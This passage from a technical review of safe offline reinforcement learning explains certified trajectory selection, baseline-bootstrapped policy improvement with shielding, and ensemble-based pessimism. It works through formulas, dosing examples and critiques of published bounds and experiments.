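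Selecting whole trajectories was essential. The usual alternative gives more weight to individual steps that look safe. When Haroon and Fleming did this with exact costs instead of the learned scores, costs still reached 235 on HalfCheetah and 169 on Ant, another simulated walking robot, against a budget of 20. Avoiding a hazard can take many coordinated steps, and reweighting single steps breaks up the sequence. Even a filter that used full safety labels to select safe clips met the budget on only two of 15 tasks.

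With whole trajectories, the learned policies kept their average cost within budget on 12 of the 15 tasks. Imitating every truly safe trajectory also succeeded on 12, but that requires a safety label for each trajectory in the log. Using a classifier trained on only the 200 judgements succeeded on 11, so the clip comparisons added little to the policies' safety. Their main benefit was that all 200 judgements could be kept for the test.

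The method certified its selection on only four of the 15 tasks. When it can't certify a selection, it returns a cautious one and reports it as uncertified. A certified selection can also help other algorithms. On two navigation tasks, a leading method exceeded the budget by nearly 50% when trained on the full log. When it was retrained on certified selections from all four tasks, it stayed within budget in all 36 runs.

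The certificate covers the selected trajectories, not the policy trained to imitate them. On Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, 14.5% of the selected trajectories were unsafe, below the limit of 25%, but the policy that imitated them had an average cost of 58.9, against a budget of 20. Imitation errors can lead a policy into situations that none of the selected trajectories contain.

Certificates are also less trustworthy where they are rare. Over thousands of repeated draws of the judged trajectories, the share of draws that produced a false certificate never exceeded 7.8%, below the permitted δ of 10%. But on Ant the method issued a certificate in fewer than 1% of draws, and every one of those was false. Haroon and Fleming therefore recommend estimating how often the method would certify a given log and dividing δ by that rate, which gives the largest share of certificates that could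 be false. If the method would certify one draw in five, up to half of its certificates could be false.

Their definition of a safe policy again relies on an average. A policy counts as safe if its *mean* cost is within budget, so individual episodes can exceed it. Across all 15 tasks, Haroon and Fleming found that 22.4% of episodes went over budget, compared with 62.7% for policies that imitated the whole log. All the safety judgements came from the benchmarks' own cost functions, so it is still unknown how well the method works with human judges.

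## Keeping to the current policy where data are few

A safety test accepts or rejects a candidate policy as a whole, even when the log supports some of its changes and not others. A hospital may have thousands of records of routine cases and only a handful of a rare complication. It would make sense to change how doctors treat the routine cases and keep current practice for the rare one. Sawarni and colleagues' abstaining policies take this approach for single decisions. Methods for *safe policy improvement* apply it to sequences of decisions, and most use counts of how often each action appears in the log to determine where to change the policy. "Safe" here means only that the new policy performs about as well as the baseline or better.

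### From visit counts to a margin of error

The theory covers problems with a finite number of states and actions. For each state s and action a, the analyst counts the visits N(s,a) and estimates the probability of each next state s′ as

P̂(s′ | s,a) = N(s,a,s′) / N(s,a).

The error of this estimate is the sum, over all next states, of the absolute difference between the estimated and the true probability. It runs from 0 for a perfect estimate to 2 for one that is completely wrong. With S states and A actions, the error is, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every state-action pair at once, no more than

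e(s,a) = √( (2 / N(s,a)) × ln( 2SA × 2^S / δ ) ).

The factor SA comes from a union bound over the state-action pairs, and 2^S is there because the estimate could be wrong about any subset of the next states. With 25 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.05, a pair with 1,000 visits has an error of at most 0.23. For a pair with 10 visits, the formula gives 2.26, which is too large to limit the error.

All the models that lie within these limits of the estimated one form a set of *plausible models*, and the true environment belongs to that set with probability at least 1 − δ. The aim is then to find a policy that satisfies

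Pr( value of the new policy ≥ value of the baseline − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The margin ζ (zeta) is the loss the user will tolerate. A hospital that sets ζ = 0.02 and δ = 0.05 accepts a 5% risk of losing more than two recoveries per hundred patients.

### Planning for the worst plausible model

One way to meet this condition is to pick the policy with the highest value under its least favourable plausible model, and to deploy it only if that value is at least the baseline's value under the baseline's most favourable model. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) shows that this comparison rejects good policies. Suppose nobody knows how often patients relapse after leaving hospital. Across the plausible models, the baseline's recovery rate runs from 0.50 to 0.66, and the candidate's is 0.04 higher in every one of them. The candidate still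 fails because its worst case, 0.54, is below the baseline's best case, 0.66. The baseline would also fail if compared with itself, since its worst case is 0.50.

Petrik and colleagues instead evaluate both policies in the same model and look for the policy with the largest guaranteed gain over the current one. In the relapse example, that gain is 0.04, so the candidate passes. Errors common to both policies cancel out, as they do in an interval on a difference.

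The best policy by this criterion may have to randomise. In one of their examples, two models are plausible. One action gains 1 over the baseline in the first model and nothing in the second, and another action does the reverse. Neither action guarantees a gain, but choosing between them with equal probability gains 0.5 on average whichever model is true.

Finding the policy with the largest guaranteed gain is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves large cases in reasonable time. Petrik and colleagues offer an approximation that treats the outcomes of the baseline's own actions as known exactly. This is sensible if the baseline always takes the same action in a given state and the log is large. If the baseline takes every action some of the time, the approximation amounts to assuming that the whole estimated model is correct.

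### Copying the baseline

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, chose a method that is easy to compute over a search for the best guaranteed gain. Their algorithm, SPIBB, optimises the policy in the estimated model but copies the baseline wherever there are too few data. "Bootstrapping" here means this copying, not the resampling described in earlier sections.

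The user chooses a threshold N₀, and the algorithm then works as follows:

1. In every state, each action with fewer than N₀ visits keeps the probability that the baseline gives it.
2. All the remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated long-run value among those with enough visits.
3. The algorithm recalculates the long-run values for the new policy and repeats step 2 until the policy stops changing.

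Suppose 50 patients in the log reached a certain state at their last decision, where doctors choose between three doses, and N₀ is 10.

| Dose | Patients | Recovered | Baseline's probability | Ordinary learning | SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 25 | 14 (56%) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 20 | 13 (65%) | 0.4 | 0 | 0.9 |
| High | 5 | 5 (100%) | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

A learner that relies only on the estimated recovery rates gives everyone the high dose, because all five patients who received it recovered. If the true recovery rate on that dose were 50%, this would still happen in one of every 32 such states on average, and a problem with hundreds of states will contain several such flukes. SPIBB keeps the probability of the high dose at 0.1 and moves the low dose's probability to the medium dose. The estimated gain is 0.5 × (0.65 − 0.56) = 0.045, which doesn't depend on the five patients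 because both policies give the high dose equally often.

SPIBB keeps the baseline's probability for a rare action even when that action looks bad. If none of the five patients had recovered, it would still give the high dose to 10% of patients. Laroche and colleagues therefore also tested a variant that may lower the probability of a rare action but never raise it. In this example the variant would give everyone the medium dose, but it has no proven guarantee.

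SPIBB can change the policy in a state only if at least two of that state's actions reach the threshold. If the log came from doctors who always gave the same dose in a given state, SPIBB must keep giving that dose.

For the main version, Laroche and colleagues prove the guarantee with the margin

ζ = 4 Vmax e₀ / (1 − γ) − (gain predicted by the estimated model),

where e₀ is the error bound for a pair with N₀ visits and Vmax is the largest possible value. Earlier results required *every* pair to have many visits, but here only the pairs that SPIBB is free to change need them. The proof treats the copied actions as part of the environment, so the log has to show what happens when the baseline makes those choices. This is why the theory assumes that the baseline produced the log, and that the analyst knows its probabilities.

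### What the experiments found

The main test was a gridworld of five by five squares. A move goes in the intended direction 75% of the time, in the opposite direction 5% of the time and to each side 10% of the time. Reaching the far corner earns a reward of 1, discounted by a factor of 0.95 per step. The baseline had a value of 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. Laroche and colleagues repeated the experiment 100,000 times, each time generating new logs of 10 to 10,000 trajectories and training a policy with every method. They reported the average value of the trained policies and the average over the worst 1% of runs. This second average reflects bad luck with the log, unlike the CVaR in the previous section, which described bad outcomes for individual patients.

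Ordinary learning beat the baseline on average but fell well short of the optimum, and larger logs did not always help. Its worst runs were very poor, sometimes even with large logs. The baseline takes some actions so rarely that a log of thousands of trajectories may contain them only once or twice, and the learner then bases its policy on chance results.

Policies planned for the worst plausible model did worse than those from ordinary learning. They stayed in the middle of the grid, where the log had the most data and clearly showed no reward, instead of heading for the goal. The full method includes a final test that rejects such policies and returns the baseline, but the reported results leave it out because it rejected every policy in these experiments.

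Another method subtracted a penalty of κ/√N(s,a) from each reward. With κ = 0.003, its average performance was among the best, although some runs on small logs were disastrous. With κ at 0.002 or below, it behaved like ordinary learning, and at 0.004 or above, it avoided the goal. Laroche and colleagues estimate that theory calls for a κ of about 100.

Both versions of SPIBB came close to the best average, and the variant's worst 1% of runs stayed above the baseline. The main version was slightly unsafe with a low threshold and only 10 trajectories, but with a threshold of 20 both versions were safe and still came close to the optimum on large logs. Thomas and colleagues' algorithm with a held-out test was also nearly safe, though further from the optimum. That result used δ = 0.9, so the algorithm's "lower bound" had a confidence of only 10%.

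When a random policy produced the log, both versions of SPIBB still did better than the other methods in the worst runs, but they were not entirely safe with thresholds of 10 or less and at most 20 trajectories. The variant also lost its advantage over the main version. It normally benefits because a sensible baseline tends to avoid bad actions, so the actions missing from the log are often not worth taking. A random policy doesn't avoid bad actions, so its log lacks this pattern.

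In a second set of tests, on randomly generated problems, the quality of the baseline mattered most. With a poor baseline, ordinary learning performed better and was safer, and SPIBB was too cautious on small logs. With a baseline close to the optimum, only SPIBB was safe by Laroche and colleagues' standard, which tolerated a small loss in the worst runs. A hospital whose current practice is bad therefore has less reason to use SPIBB.

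Laroche and colleagues also adapted SPIBB to a neural network that steers a simulated helicopter. The states are continuous, which makes exact counts useless, so they counted similar states according to their distance instead. Ordinary deep learning produced policies that performed worse than the baseline on average. SPIBB improved on the baseline's average performance when the threshold was at least 1, and on its performance in the worst 10% of runs when the threshold was at least 8.

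### Allowing small changes to rare actions

SPIBB treats an action with 9 visits as unknown and one with 10 as known. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace this cut-off with a budget for change. In every state, the new policy π must satisfy

Σₐ e(s,a) × | π(a|s) − baseline(a|s) | ≤ ε.

A rarely tried action has a larger error bound e(s,a), so changing its probability uses more of the budget. SPIBB is the special case in which rarely tried actions have an infinite error bound and all others have the same finite one.

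In the three-dose example, let the errors be 1/√N, or 0.20, 0.22 and 0.45 for the low, medium and high doses, and let the budget ε be 0.1. Moving a share m of patients from the low dose to the high one uses (0.20 + 0.45) × m of the budget, so m can be at most about 0.15. Soft-SPIBB makes that move because it offers the largest estimated gain per unit of budget, and the high dose's probability rises from 0.10 to 0.25. If the true recovery rate were 0.40 on the high dose and 0.56 on the low one, there would be about 2.5 fewer recoveries per hundred patients. Ordinary learning, which gives everyone the high dose, would lose far more recoveries.

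Nadjahi and colleagues found that Soft-SPIBB was safer than SPIBB and had better average results, in a gridworld and with a neural network on a navigation task. The theory is less satisfactory. They prove that if the algorithm makes a single round of changes, the loss is at most ε Vmax / (1 − γ) with probability at least 1 − δ. For repeated rounds, which usually find better policies, the proof also assumes that the uncertainty about the next state and action is not, on average, much larger than the uncertainty about the current ones. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues note in *More for Less* (2023) that this assumption rarely holds.

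### How many visits the guarantee needs

Wienhöft and colleagues also reduced the amount of data that SPIBB's guarantee requires. Much of that amount comes from the term 2^S, which arises because an action could lead to any of the S states. They replace each action's outcome with a chain of yes-or-no questions, for example: did the patient recover, if not, did the patient's condition stay the same, and if not, did it get worse? The probability of a yes-or-no answer is easier to bound. The chains add at most S²A artificial states, but this number appears only inside a logarithm, which becomes ln(8S²A²/δ). The longer model is used only in the proof, so nobody has to build it.

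The required count follows from SPIBB's margin. The gain predicted by the model isn't known in advance, so leave it out and set

ζ = 4 Vmax e₀ / (1 − γ), with e₀ = √( (2/N₀) ln(8S²A²/δ) ).

Squaring both sides and solving for N₀ gives

N₀ = 32 Vmax² / ( ζ² (1 − γ)² ) × ln( 8S²A² / δ ).

With 25 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95, Vmax = 1, ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the fraction is 1,280,000 and the logarithm is 14.3, so each pair needs about **18.3 million visits**. Laroche and colleagues' original bound gives 32.8 million. Wienhöft and colleagues further reduce the number to about 13 million by calculating the yes-or-no intervals more exactly.

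Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, print the formula with ζ in place of ζ², which would give 1.8 million visits, a tenth of the correct number. The derivation shows that ζ should be squared, as does the usual rule that halving an error takes four times as much data.

Experiments use thresholds nearer 10. The next table reverses the calculation and gives the loss that the same bound permits at various thresholds, before subtracting the predicted gain.

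| Threshold N₀ | Permitted loss ζ |
|---|---|
| 10 | 135 |
| 1,000 | 13.5 |
| 100,000 | 1.35 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.43 |
| 18,300,000 | 0.10 |

The gridworld's baseline is worth 0.4 and no policy there is worth less than 0, so the largest possible loss is 0.4. A guarantee that the new policy will lose no more than 135 is therefore true of every policy. Unless the model predicted a gain, the bound would not rule anything out even with a million visits per pair.

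Soft-SPIBB's guarantee for a single round of changes has the same difficulty. With the same settings and 10 visits to each of two actions, it allows the policy to move only about 0.2% of the probability from one to the other.

The bounds are this loose because they assume that every estimate is wrong in the most harmful direction at every step, when in fact many of the errors cancel. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, rewards matter for about 20 steps, and the factor 1/(1 − γ)² multiplies the required data by 400. Visit counts also don't reflect how predictable an action's results are.

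### What is left at practical thresholds

At a threshold of 10, the theorem provides no useful number, but SPIBB still never gives a rare action more probability than the baseline does, which is why it worked in the three-dose example. It therefore can't build a policy around a treatment that happened to succeed five times. That removes one common cause of disastrous policies, though it doesn't protect against an action with 12 visits and 12 lucky results.

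The other support comes from experiments in which the researchers could run the trained policies and see how the worst ones performed. A hospital has only one log and can't do this, so it has to borrow a threshold from problems that may be quite unlike its own. Wienhöft and colleagues call the required counts infeasible in practice and also set their thresholds by hand. They then used the new bounds to find lower thresholds with the same permitted loss, and in the gridworld the policy began to improve with logs about half as large. This is a useful gain in efficiency, but when the permitted loss exceeds any possible loss, keeping it the same doesn't show that the lower threshold is equally safe.

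A reasonable approach is to use SPIBB to propose a candidate policy, then run the held-out safety test on it. SPIBB keeps the candidate close enough to the baseline to have a good chance of passing, and the test's guarantee holds even if SPIBB's threshold was chosen arbitrarily.

### Pooling data across states

Another way to close the gap is to get more information from each visit. Engelen and colleagues consider problems in which the analyst knows that certain probabilities are equal but not their values. In their version of the gridworld, for instance, the chance of slipping is the same on every square. Their *parametric SPIBB* adds up the visits to all pairs that share the same probabilities and compares the total with the threshold. If 100 pairs share the same probabilities and each has 10 visits, every pair counts as having 1,000 visits.

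Each test used 1,024 random seeds. In the gridworld and in a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors, parametric SPIBB needed less than a hundredth of the data that SPIBB needed. Removing actions whose best possible result was worse than what the policy could guarantee by other means improved efficiency by a similar factor in two other problems. This step requires no data, only knowledge of the rewards and of which transitions can occur.

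Pooling made some of the worst runs worse, because one mistaken estimate then affects many states. In the game, after the player chooses rock, the simulated opponent plays paper with probability 0.4, and rock and scissors with probability 0.3 each. The best reply is scissors, but a learner will prefer paper if it estimates the probability of rock at above one third. With 200 pooled observations, it makes this mistake about 15% of the time, and then repeats it in every state where the player's last choice was rock. With 1,000 observations, the mistake occurs about 1% of the time. Engelen and colleagues found that raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 largely removed the problem. Separate estimates would be less accurate individually, but their errors would partly cancel over a game.

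Engelen and colleagues point out that all the observed losses stayed within the permitted ζ. For the game, ζ was 41.4 with a threshold of 200 and 19.1 with a threshold of 1,000. A win scores 1 and a defeat −1, so over 20 rounds a policy can do at most 40 points worse than another. The limit of 41.4 therefore excludes nothing, though 19.1 is below the maximum.

Pooling also depends on the analyst being right about what is shared. If two wards have different relapse rates and the analyst treats them as equal, more data will make the estimate more precise without removing its bias.

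### Shielding the baseline

SPIBB assumes that the baseline is an acceptable policy to fall back on. If doctors occasionally use a dangerous combination of drugs, SPIBB will copy that habit wherever data are scarce. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a *shield*, which blocks actions that carry too high a risk. The analyst has to say which states are unsafe, which states are the goal, and which transitions are possible. The method then has four steps:

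1. Use the visit counts to put an interval around each transition probability, so that all the intervals are correct together with probability at least 1 − δ.
2. For each action, assume the least favourable probabilities within the intervals and calculate the chance of reaching the goal without entering an unsafe state, if the policy acts as safely as possible afterwards.
3. Block the action if its risk of failure is not below a limit θ.
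4. Remove the blocked actions from the baseline, share their probability equally among the allowed ones, and run SPIBB with this shielded baseline.

With few visits, the intervals contribute almost nothing. In a problem with 800 possible transitions and δ = 0.1, three visits give a margin of ±1.27 around a probability, and a margin of ±0.1 takes about 480 visits. In small logs the shield therefore relies mainly on what the analyst has specified about unsafe states and possible transitions. That information can be very valuable, but SPIBB on its own doesn't have it, so a comparison between the two partly measures the benefit of the extra information.

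Galesloot and colleagues compared the two methods on four simulated problems, with 1,000 runs each and thresholds of 3 or 7 visits. With small logs, shielding generally improved both the average and the worst 1% of runs. With large logs, the two methods usually performed similarly. The largest gain was in a version of Pac-Man with about 118,000 states, where the worst 1% of shielded runs beat the average unshielded run at every log size. On Frozen Lake, a grid with holes in the ice, shielded policies learned from small logs avoided the holes but never reached the goal.

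These results measure safety only indirectly. Only the unsafe states had negative rewards, so a policy with a negative value must sometimes enter them, but a policy with a positive value may enter them too.

The limit θ also applies to each action separately and does not account for risks already taken. Suppose θ is 0.2 and an action has a 10% chance of causing harm, after which the policy could avoid all further risk. The shield allows the action. If the policy takes it ten times, the total risk of harm is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A hospital that wants to limit the risk over a whole course of treatment has to test the total risk directly.

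SPIBB's performance guarantee also now compares the new policy with the shielded baseline. If the shield has blocked a useful treatment because data on it were scarce, the shielded baseline may be worse than what the doctors do today, and so may the new policy. The safety test should therefore use the original baseline's value.

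## Penalising uncertainty with ensembles of value functions

Visit counts show where a log has little data only if states repeat. When dozens of measurements describe each patient, no two patients are alike, so analysts use neural networks to generalise from similar cases. To find where the predictions are unreliable, they can train several networks on the same log and measure how much their predictions differ. Pessimistic algorithms subtract a penalty for that difference from the estimated value. The penalty prevents many disastrous policies, but the penalised value isn't a lower confidence bound.

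### Why actions missing from the log look too good

Fitted Q-evaluation estimates the value of a fixed policy. *Q-learning* searches for the best policy, so it gives each logged row the target

r + γ × (highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′).

The highest prediction tends to be too high, as does the estimate for the best-looking policy in a search. If ten doses all have a true value of 0.5, and the predictions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest of the ten averages 0.65. The target for the previous decision then includes this inflated value. If this happens at every step and γ is 0.95, the excess builds up to about 0.154/0.05 = 3.1, so actions worth 0.5 appear to be worth 3.6.

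The errors are usually largest for actions that the log doesn't contain, because training fits predictions to their targets only for logged actions. An, Moon and colleagues (2021) explain in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* that a batch learner can't correct these errors by trying the actions, so its policy drifts towards the ones whose values are most exaggerated.

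### Subtracting disagreement

The usual remedy is to train N networks from different random starting weights and value each action at

mean of the N predictions − β × standard deviation of the N predictions.

Suppose five networks predict recovery rates of 0.59, 0.60, 0.61, 0.62 and 0.63 for a low dose, and 0.45, 0.50, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.90 for a high dose that doctors rarely gave. The high dose has the higher mean, 0.68 against 0.61. With β = 1, the penalised values are 0.51 for the high dose and 0.60 for the low dose, so the learner chooses the low dose.

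Many algorithms use the lowest of the N predictions instead. If the predictions are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, the lowest is on average about

m − Φ⁻¹( (N − π/8) / (N − π/4 + 1) ) × σ,

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations and π is the number 3.14. The multiplier is about 0.6 for two networks, 1.6 for ten, 2.3 for 50 and 3.0 for 500. Adding networks therefore increases the penalty, though more and more slowly.

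An and colleagues tested this with SAC-N, a standard actor-critic algorithm with N value networks instead of two. Actor-critic algorithms train a policy alongside its value estimates. With enough networks, SAC-N clearly outperformed the leading method of the time on logs from simulated robots. They also checked whether disagreement was informative by comparing logged actions with random ones while training ten networks. Throughout training, the networks disagreed more about the random actions, and the penalties on those actions were larger.

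The right number of networks can lie in a narrow range. Nguyen, Luu and colleagues (2026) varied the number for a simulated walking robot in *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning*. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert.

| Networks | Score of the learned policy | Average predicted value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 3 × 10¹¹ |
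| 5 | 92.9 | 410 |
| 10 | 112.8 | 373 |
| 15 | 23 | −5 × 10⁶ |
| 20 | 0.4 | −2 × 10¹² |

Using two networks led to runaway overestimation, while using 15 or 20 led to runaway pessimism. Going from 10 to 15 networks raises the multiplier in the formula only from 1.6 to 1.75, but each penalised value becomes part of the target for an earlier decision, so a slightly excessive penalty can grow with each round of training.

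Model-based methods apply the same idea to predictions of what happens next. MOPO trains several models of the environment and lowers the reward by a multiple of their uncertainty about the next state. MOReL ends the trajectory with a large penalty when it reaches a state-action pair on which its models disagree strongly. In both, the policy learns in simulation to avoid situations the models can't predict.

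### When a shared target turns the penalty into a bonus

The networks need targets to train on, and an algorithm can compute these in two ways. With *independent* targets, network i learns from its own prediction of the future:

yᵢ = r + γ Qᵢ(s′, π(s′)).

With a *shared* target, all the networks learn from the same penalised prediction:

y = r + γ ( mean of Q(s′, π(s′)) − standard deviation of Q(s′, π(s′)) ).

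Both versions subtract the standard deviation again when the policy uses the values. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) showed that shared targets, then the more common choice, can make the final estimate too optimistic.

Their proof concerns extremely wide networks, whose training follows an exact formula. Let Aᵢ be the part of network i's random starting predictions that training doesn't remove. Let C be a matrix that describes how the prediction for each next state and action responds to the targets of the logged rows. The sum B = 1 + γC + γ²C² + ... then carries an effect back through all the earlier decisions. After many rounds of training, the penalties are

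independent targets: √( average of (B Aᵢ)² )

shared targets: B × √( average of Aᵢ² ).

The two formulas differ only in the order of the steps. With independent targets, each network's error passes through the whole sequence of decisions before the spread is calculated. The spread is the square root of an average of squares, so it can't be negative, and this penalty never becomes a bonus. With shared targets, the spread is calculated first and B is then applied to it. This penalty can become a bonus because B can contain negative numbers. A neural network that lowers its prediction for one input may raise it for another.

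In a small example, the networks' leftover errors have standard deviations of 1 at state-action pair X and 0.1 at pair Y, and lowering the future value at X by 1 raises the prediction at Y by 0.5. With a shared target, the penalty of 1 at X raises the value at Y by 0.5, while Y's own penalty lowers it by only 0.1, leaving a net bonus of 0.4 at Y. With independent targets, the errors from X reach Y with their sign reversed but still add to the spread there. If the errors at X and Y are uncorrelated, the penalty at Y is √(0.5² + 0.1²) = 0.51.

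Ghasemipour and colleagues then tested how easily this happens. They generated 1,000 small random problems, each with a log of five episodes of five steps, and calculated the shared-target penalty for linear models, excluding runs in which the calculation would diverge. In 221 of the 1,000 runs, the penalty was a bonus for at least some state-action pairs. The fault is therefore easy to produce, but each log had only 25 rows to fit 60 input numbers, so the simulation doesn't measure how common the fault is in realistic problems.

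Their algorithm, MSG, uses independent targets. The hardest test was a set of mazes in which a simulated four-legged robot had to reach the far corner after learning from a log of runs along arbitrary paths. In the two versions of the largest maze, MSG with 64 networks scored 73 and 71 out of 100, against 40 and 48 for the best earlier method. With four networks it scored 47 and 58. Versions with shared targets failed completely in the medium and large mazes, although their code differed from MSG's by only two lines.

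These results are from 2022, and the advantage depended on the task. On easier running and hopping tasks, four networks with a shared minimum did as well as MSG, but with 64 networks the shared version got much worse on seven of 12 logs. EDAC, an ensemble method that uses a shared minimum, has the highest average (92.9) in the published scores for nine such tasks collected in Upadhyay's *UNIQ* (2026). ReBRAC, a carefully tuned method with only two value networks, averages 89.7. Shared targets can work well in practice, even though nothing rules out a bonus.

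MSG was also insufficient by itself on most of the maze tasks, so Ghasemipour and colleagues usually added a second penalty that lowers the values of the policy's own actions and raises those of logged actions. They found this penalty necessary when the log contained only expert behaviour. An ensemble trained on such a log has no examples of poor actions, so its disagreement is weak evidence of which actions are poor.

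### Errors that the networks share

Disagreement measures how the networks' errors differ, so it does not reveal an error they all share. If recovery in the log improves steadily up to the highest dose that doctors gave, every network may extend that trend to a higher dose that is toxic. Their estimates for that dose would then be similar but far too high.

If each network's error has a standard deviation of σ and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, then

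typical disagreement = σ √(1 − ρ)

typical error of the mean = σ √( ρ + (1 − ρ)/N ).

With ten networks and σ = 0.1, independent errors give a disagreement of 0.10 and an error of 0.03, so disagreement overstates the uncertainty. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the disagreement falls to 0.03 while the error rises to 0.095. Adding more networks barely helps, because even an infinite number would leave an error of 0.095.

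High correlation is likely because the networks usually share a design and a log, and often share targets. Zou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-VI*, allow for this in an algorithm for learners that can still experiment. They add a fixed minimum amount of uncertainty to cover fluctuations that their two networks share, and check its size on separate data. In a controlled test, they knew how large the noise was. An analyst with only a hospital log doesn't know the size of the shared error, so any such minimum is partly a guess.

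An and colleagues found one form of this correlation in SAC-N, which needed 500 networks to learn reliably from one log from a hopping robot. They compared the networks' *gradients*, which show how each prediction changes as the action changes. As they added networks, the two least similar gradients became more alike, and performance was worse when the gradients were closely aligned.

The reason is geometric. The networks roughly agree on a logged action a, so at a nearby action a + kw, a distance k away in direction w, the variance of their predictions is approximately

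k² × (variance of the gradients in direction w).

If the gradients point almost the same way, this variance is tiny in at least one direction, and the policy can move in that direction with almost no penalty. For example, with ten networks, three-dimensional actions, gradients of length 1 and pairwise cosine similarities of at least 0.99, the disagreement at a distance of 0.5 in that direction is at most 0.027, although the true value may have changed by far more.

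EDAC therefore adds a diversity term to the training loss:

η × average over the log of Σ cos( gradient of Qᵢ, gradient of Qⱼ ),

where the sum runs over all pairs of networks. Minimising the loss pushes the gradients apart, so that moving away from the logged actions in any direction increases disagreement. An and colleagues needed only about a tenth as many networks with this term. But the amount of disagreement now depends on η, which the analyst sets. The term makes the networks disagree about unfamiliar actions whether their average prediction there is good or bad, so it improves the warning signal without measuring the size of the error.

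### Worst cases for a whole policy, and cheaper ensembles

Taking the minimum for each action separately can also make a policy look worse than any single network predicts. Suppose one network's estimates are 0.8 for the low dose and 0.4 for the high dose, and a second network's are the reverse. Under either network, a policy that gives each dose half the time is worth 0.6. Taking the minimum for each dose gives 0.4 for both, so the policy's estimated value also falls to 0.4.

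*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chenreddy and Delage, 2026) keeps the correlation between actions. One version evaluates the whole policy under each network and takes the lowest result, which is 0.6 in this example. Another fits an ellipsoid around 90% of the networks' predictions and uses the worst point inside it. With 1,000 logged transitions from a simulated moon lander, the ellipsoid version scored 97, against 69 for separate minimums. With 100,000 transitions, the scores were 104 and 98. The 90% is a share of the networks and doesn't mean that the ellipsoid contains the true values 90% of the time.

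Chenreddy and Delage also point out a weakness in the training objective. All the networks learn from the same target, so they fit it best when they all make the same prediction. Their disagreement would then vanish, however little data there was. Only early stopping or some other restriction prevents this, so the size of the penalty depends partly on how long the analyst trains the networks.

Other work reduces the cost. Chenreddy and Delage replace the ensemble with a single network that also learns how uncertain its predictions are, and report similar results with much less computation. The method from Nguyen and colleagues, first published in a journal in 2024, lets all the members share one large matrix W in each layer. Member k multiplies this matrix, entry by entry, by a matrix built from two short vectors:

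Wₖ = W ∘ (vₖ sₖᵀ).

For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, ten members need about 71,000 parameters instead of 655,000. The method averaged 83.6 on 15 running, hopping and walking tasks, against 71.2 for EDAC with ten networks, and trained nearly six times as fast as another ensemble method. Ghasemipour and colleagues had already tried an ensemble with the same kind of shared matrix, which did well on similar tasks but failed in the mazes with most settings. Nguyen and colleagues did not test on mazes. Sharing most of the weights may make the members' errors more alike, which would matter most in harder tasks.

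### Rescaling disagreement with held-out data

A disagreement of 0.5 may be large in one problem and negligible in another. Upadhyay's UNIQ tries to put it on a common scale with conformal prediction, which ranks errors on held-out cases. The method has four steps:

1. Train three networks to estimate the value V(s) of each state, using 80% of the log. The estimate uses only logged actions and gives extra weight to the better ones.
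2. For every transition in the other 20%, calculate the residual | r + γV(s′) − V(s) |, which measures how well the prediction for one state fits the reward and the prediction for the next. Let q be the 90th percentile of these residuals.
3. Divide the networks' disagreement about each state by q.
4. Where the result is high, give less extra weight to the better actions, which makes the estimate more cautious. Also subtract κ times the disagreement from the values used as targets.

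UNIQ averaged 85.2 over nine running, hopping and walking tasks, compared with 81.6 for the method it extends and 92.9 for EDAC. It used roughly a tenth of EDAC's estimated memory. Upadhyay also varied κ on four of the tasks, with one random seed each.

| Penalty κ, same for all tasks | Walking robot | Hopping robot, mixed log | Average of four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.5 | 58.1 | 57.7 |
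| 0.5 | 77.4 | 47.5 | 54.5 |
| 1 | 77.4 | 13.7 | 48.0 |
| 2 | 69.8 | 16.7 | 45.3 |

The same penalty of 1 scored 77.4 on one task and 13.7 on another, so rescaling did not produce a setting that worked well on every task. This may be partly because the penalty in step 4 uses the original disagreement, without dividing it by q. Among settings used for all tasks, no penalty gave the best average score. Choosing κ separately for each task raised the average to 59.4, but a version with a single network, and therefore no disagreement, reached 59.1.

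The evidence for rescaling is also weak. Upadhyay credits it with raising the hopping robot's score from 16.1 to 59.3, but the 59.3 comes from a run with κ = 0. With κ = 1 in both runs, the score was 16.1 without rescaling and 13.7 with it. One seed is too few to interpret small differences. On the walking task, two entries that appear to describe the same configuration, with κ = 0, have scores of 74.7 and 82.5.

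Conformal prediction guarantees that a new residual will be below q at least 90% of the time if the held-out transitions resemble new ones. But Upadhyay notes that dividing by q is a global rescaling and provides no guarantee for individual states. The guarantee also concerns residuals, which can be small even when the values are badly wrong. With UNIQ's discount factor of 0.99, raising every predicted value by 10 changes r + γV(s′) − V(s) by only 0.1.

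### Why a penalised value is not a lower bound

MSG's networks all learn from the same log but start from different random weights, so the standard deviation in "mean minus β standard deviations" measures how much their predictions depend on those weights. Although the formula looks like the lower end of a confidence interval, its standard deviation doesn't measure how much an estimate would vary with a different set of patients, as the spread in an episode bootstrap does.

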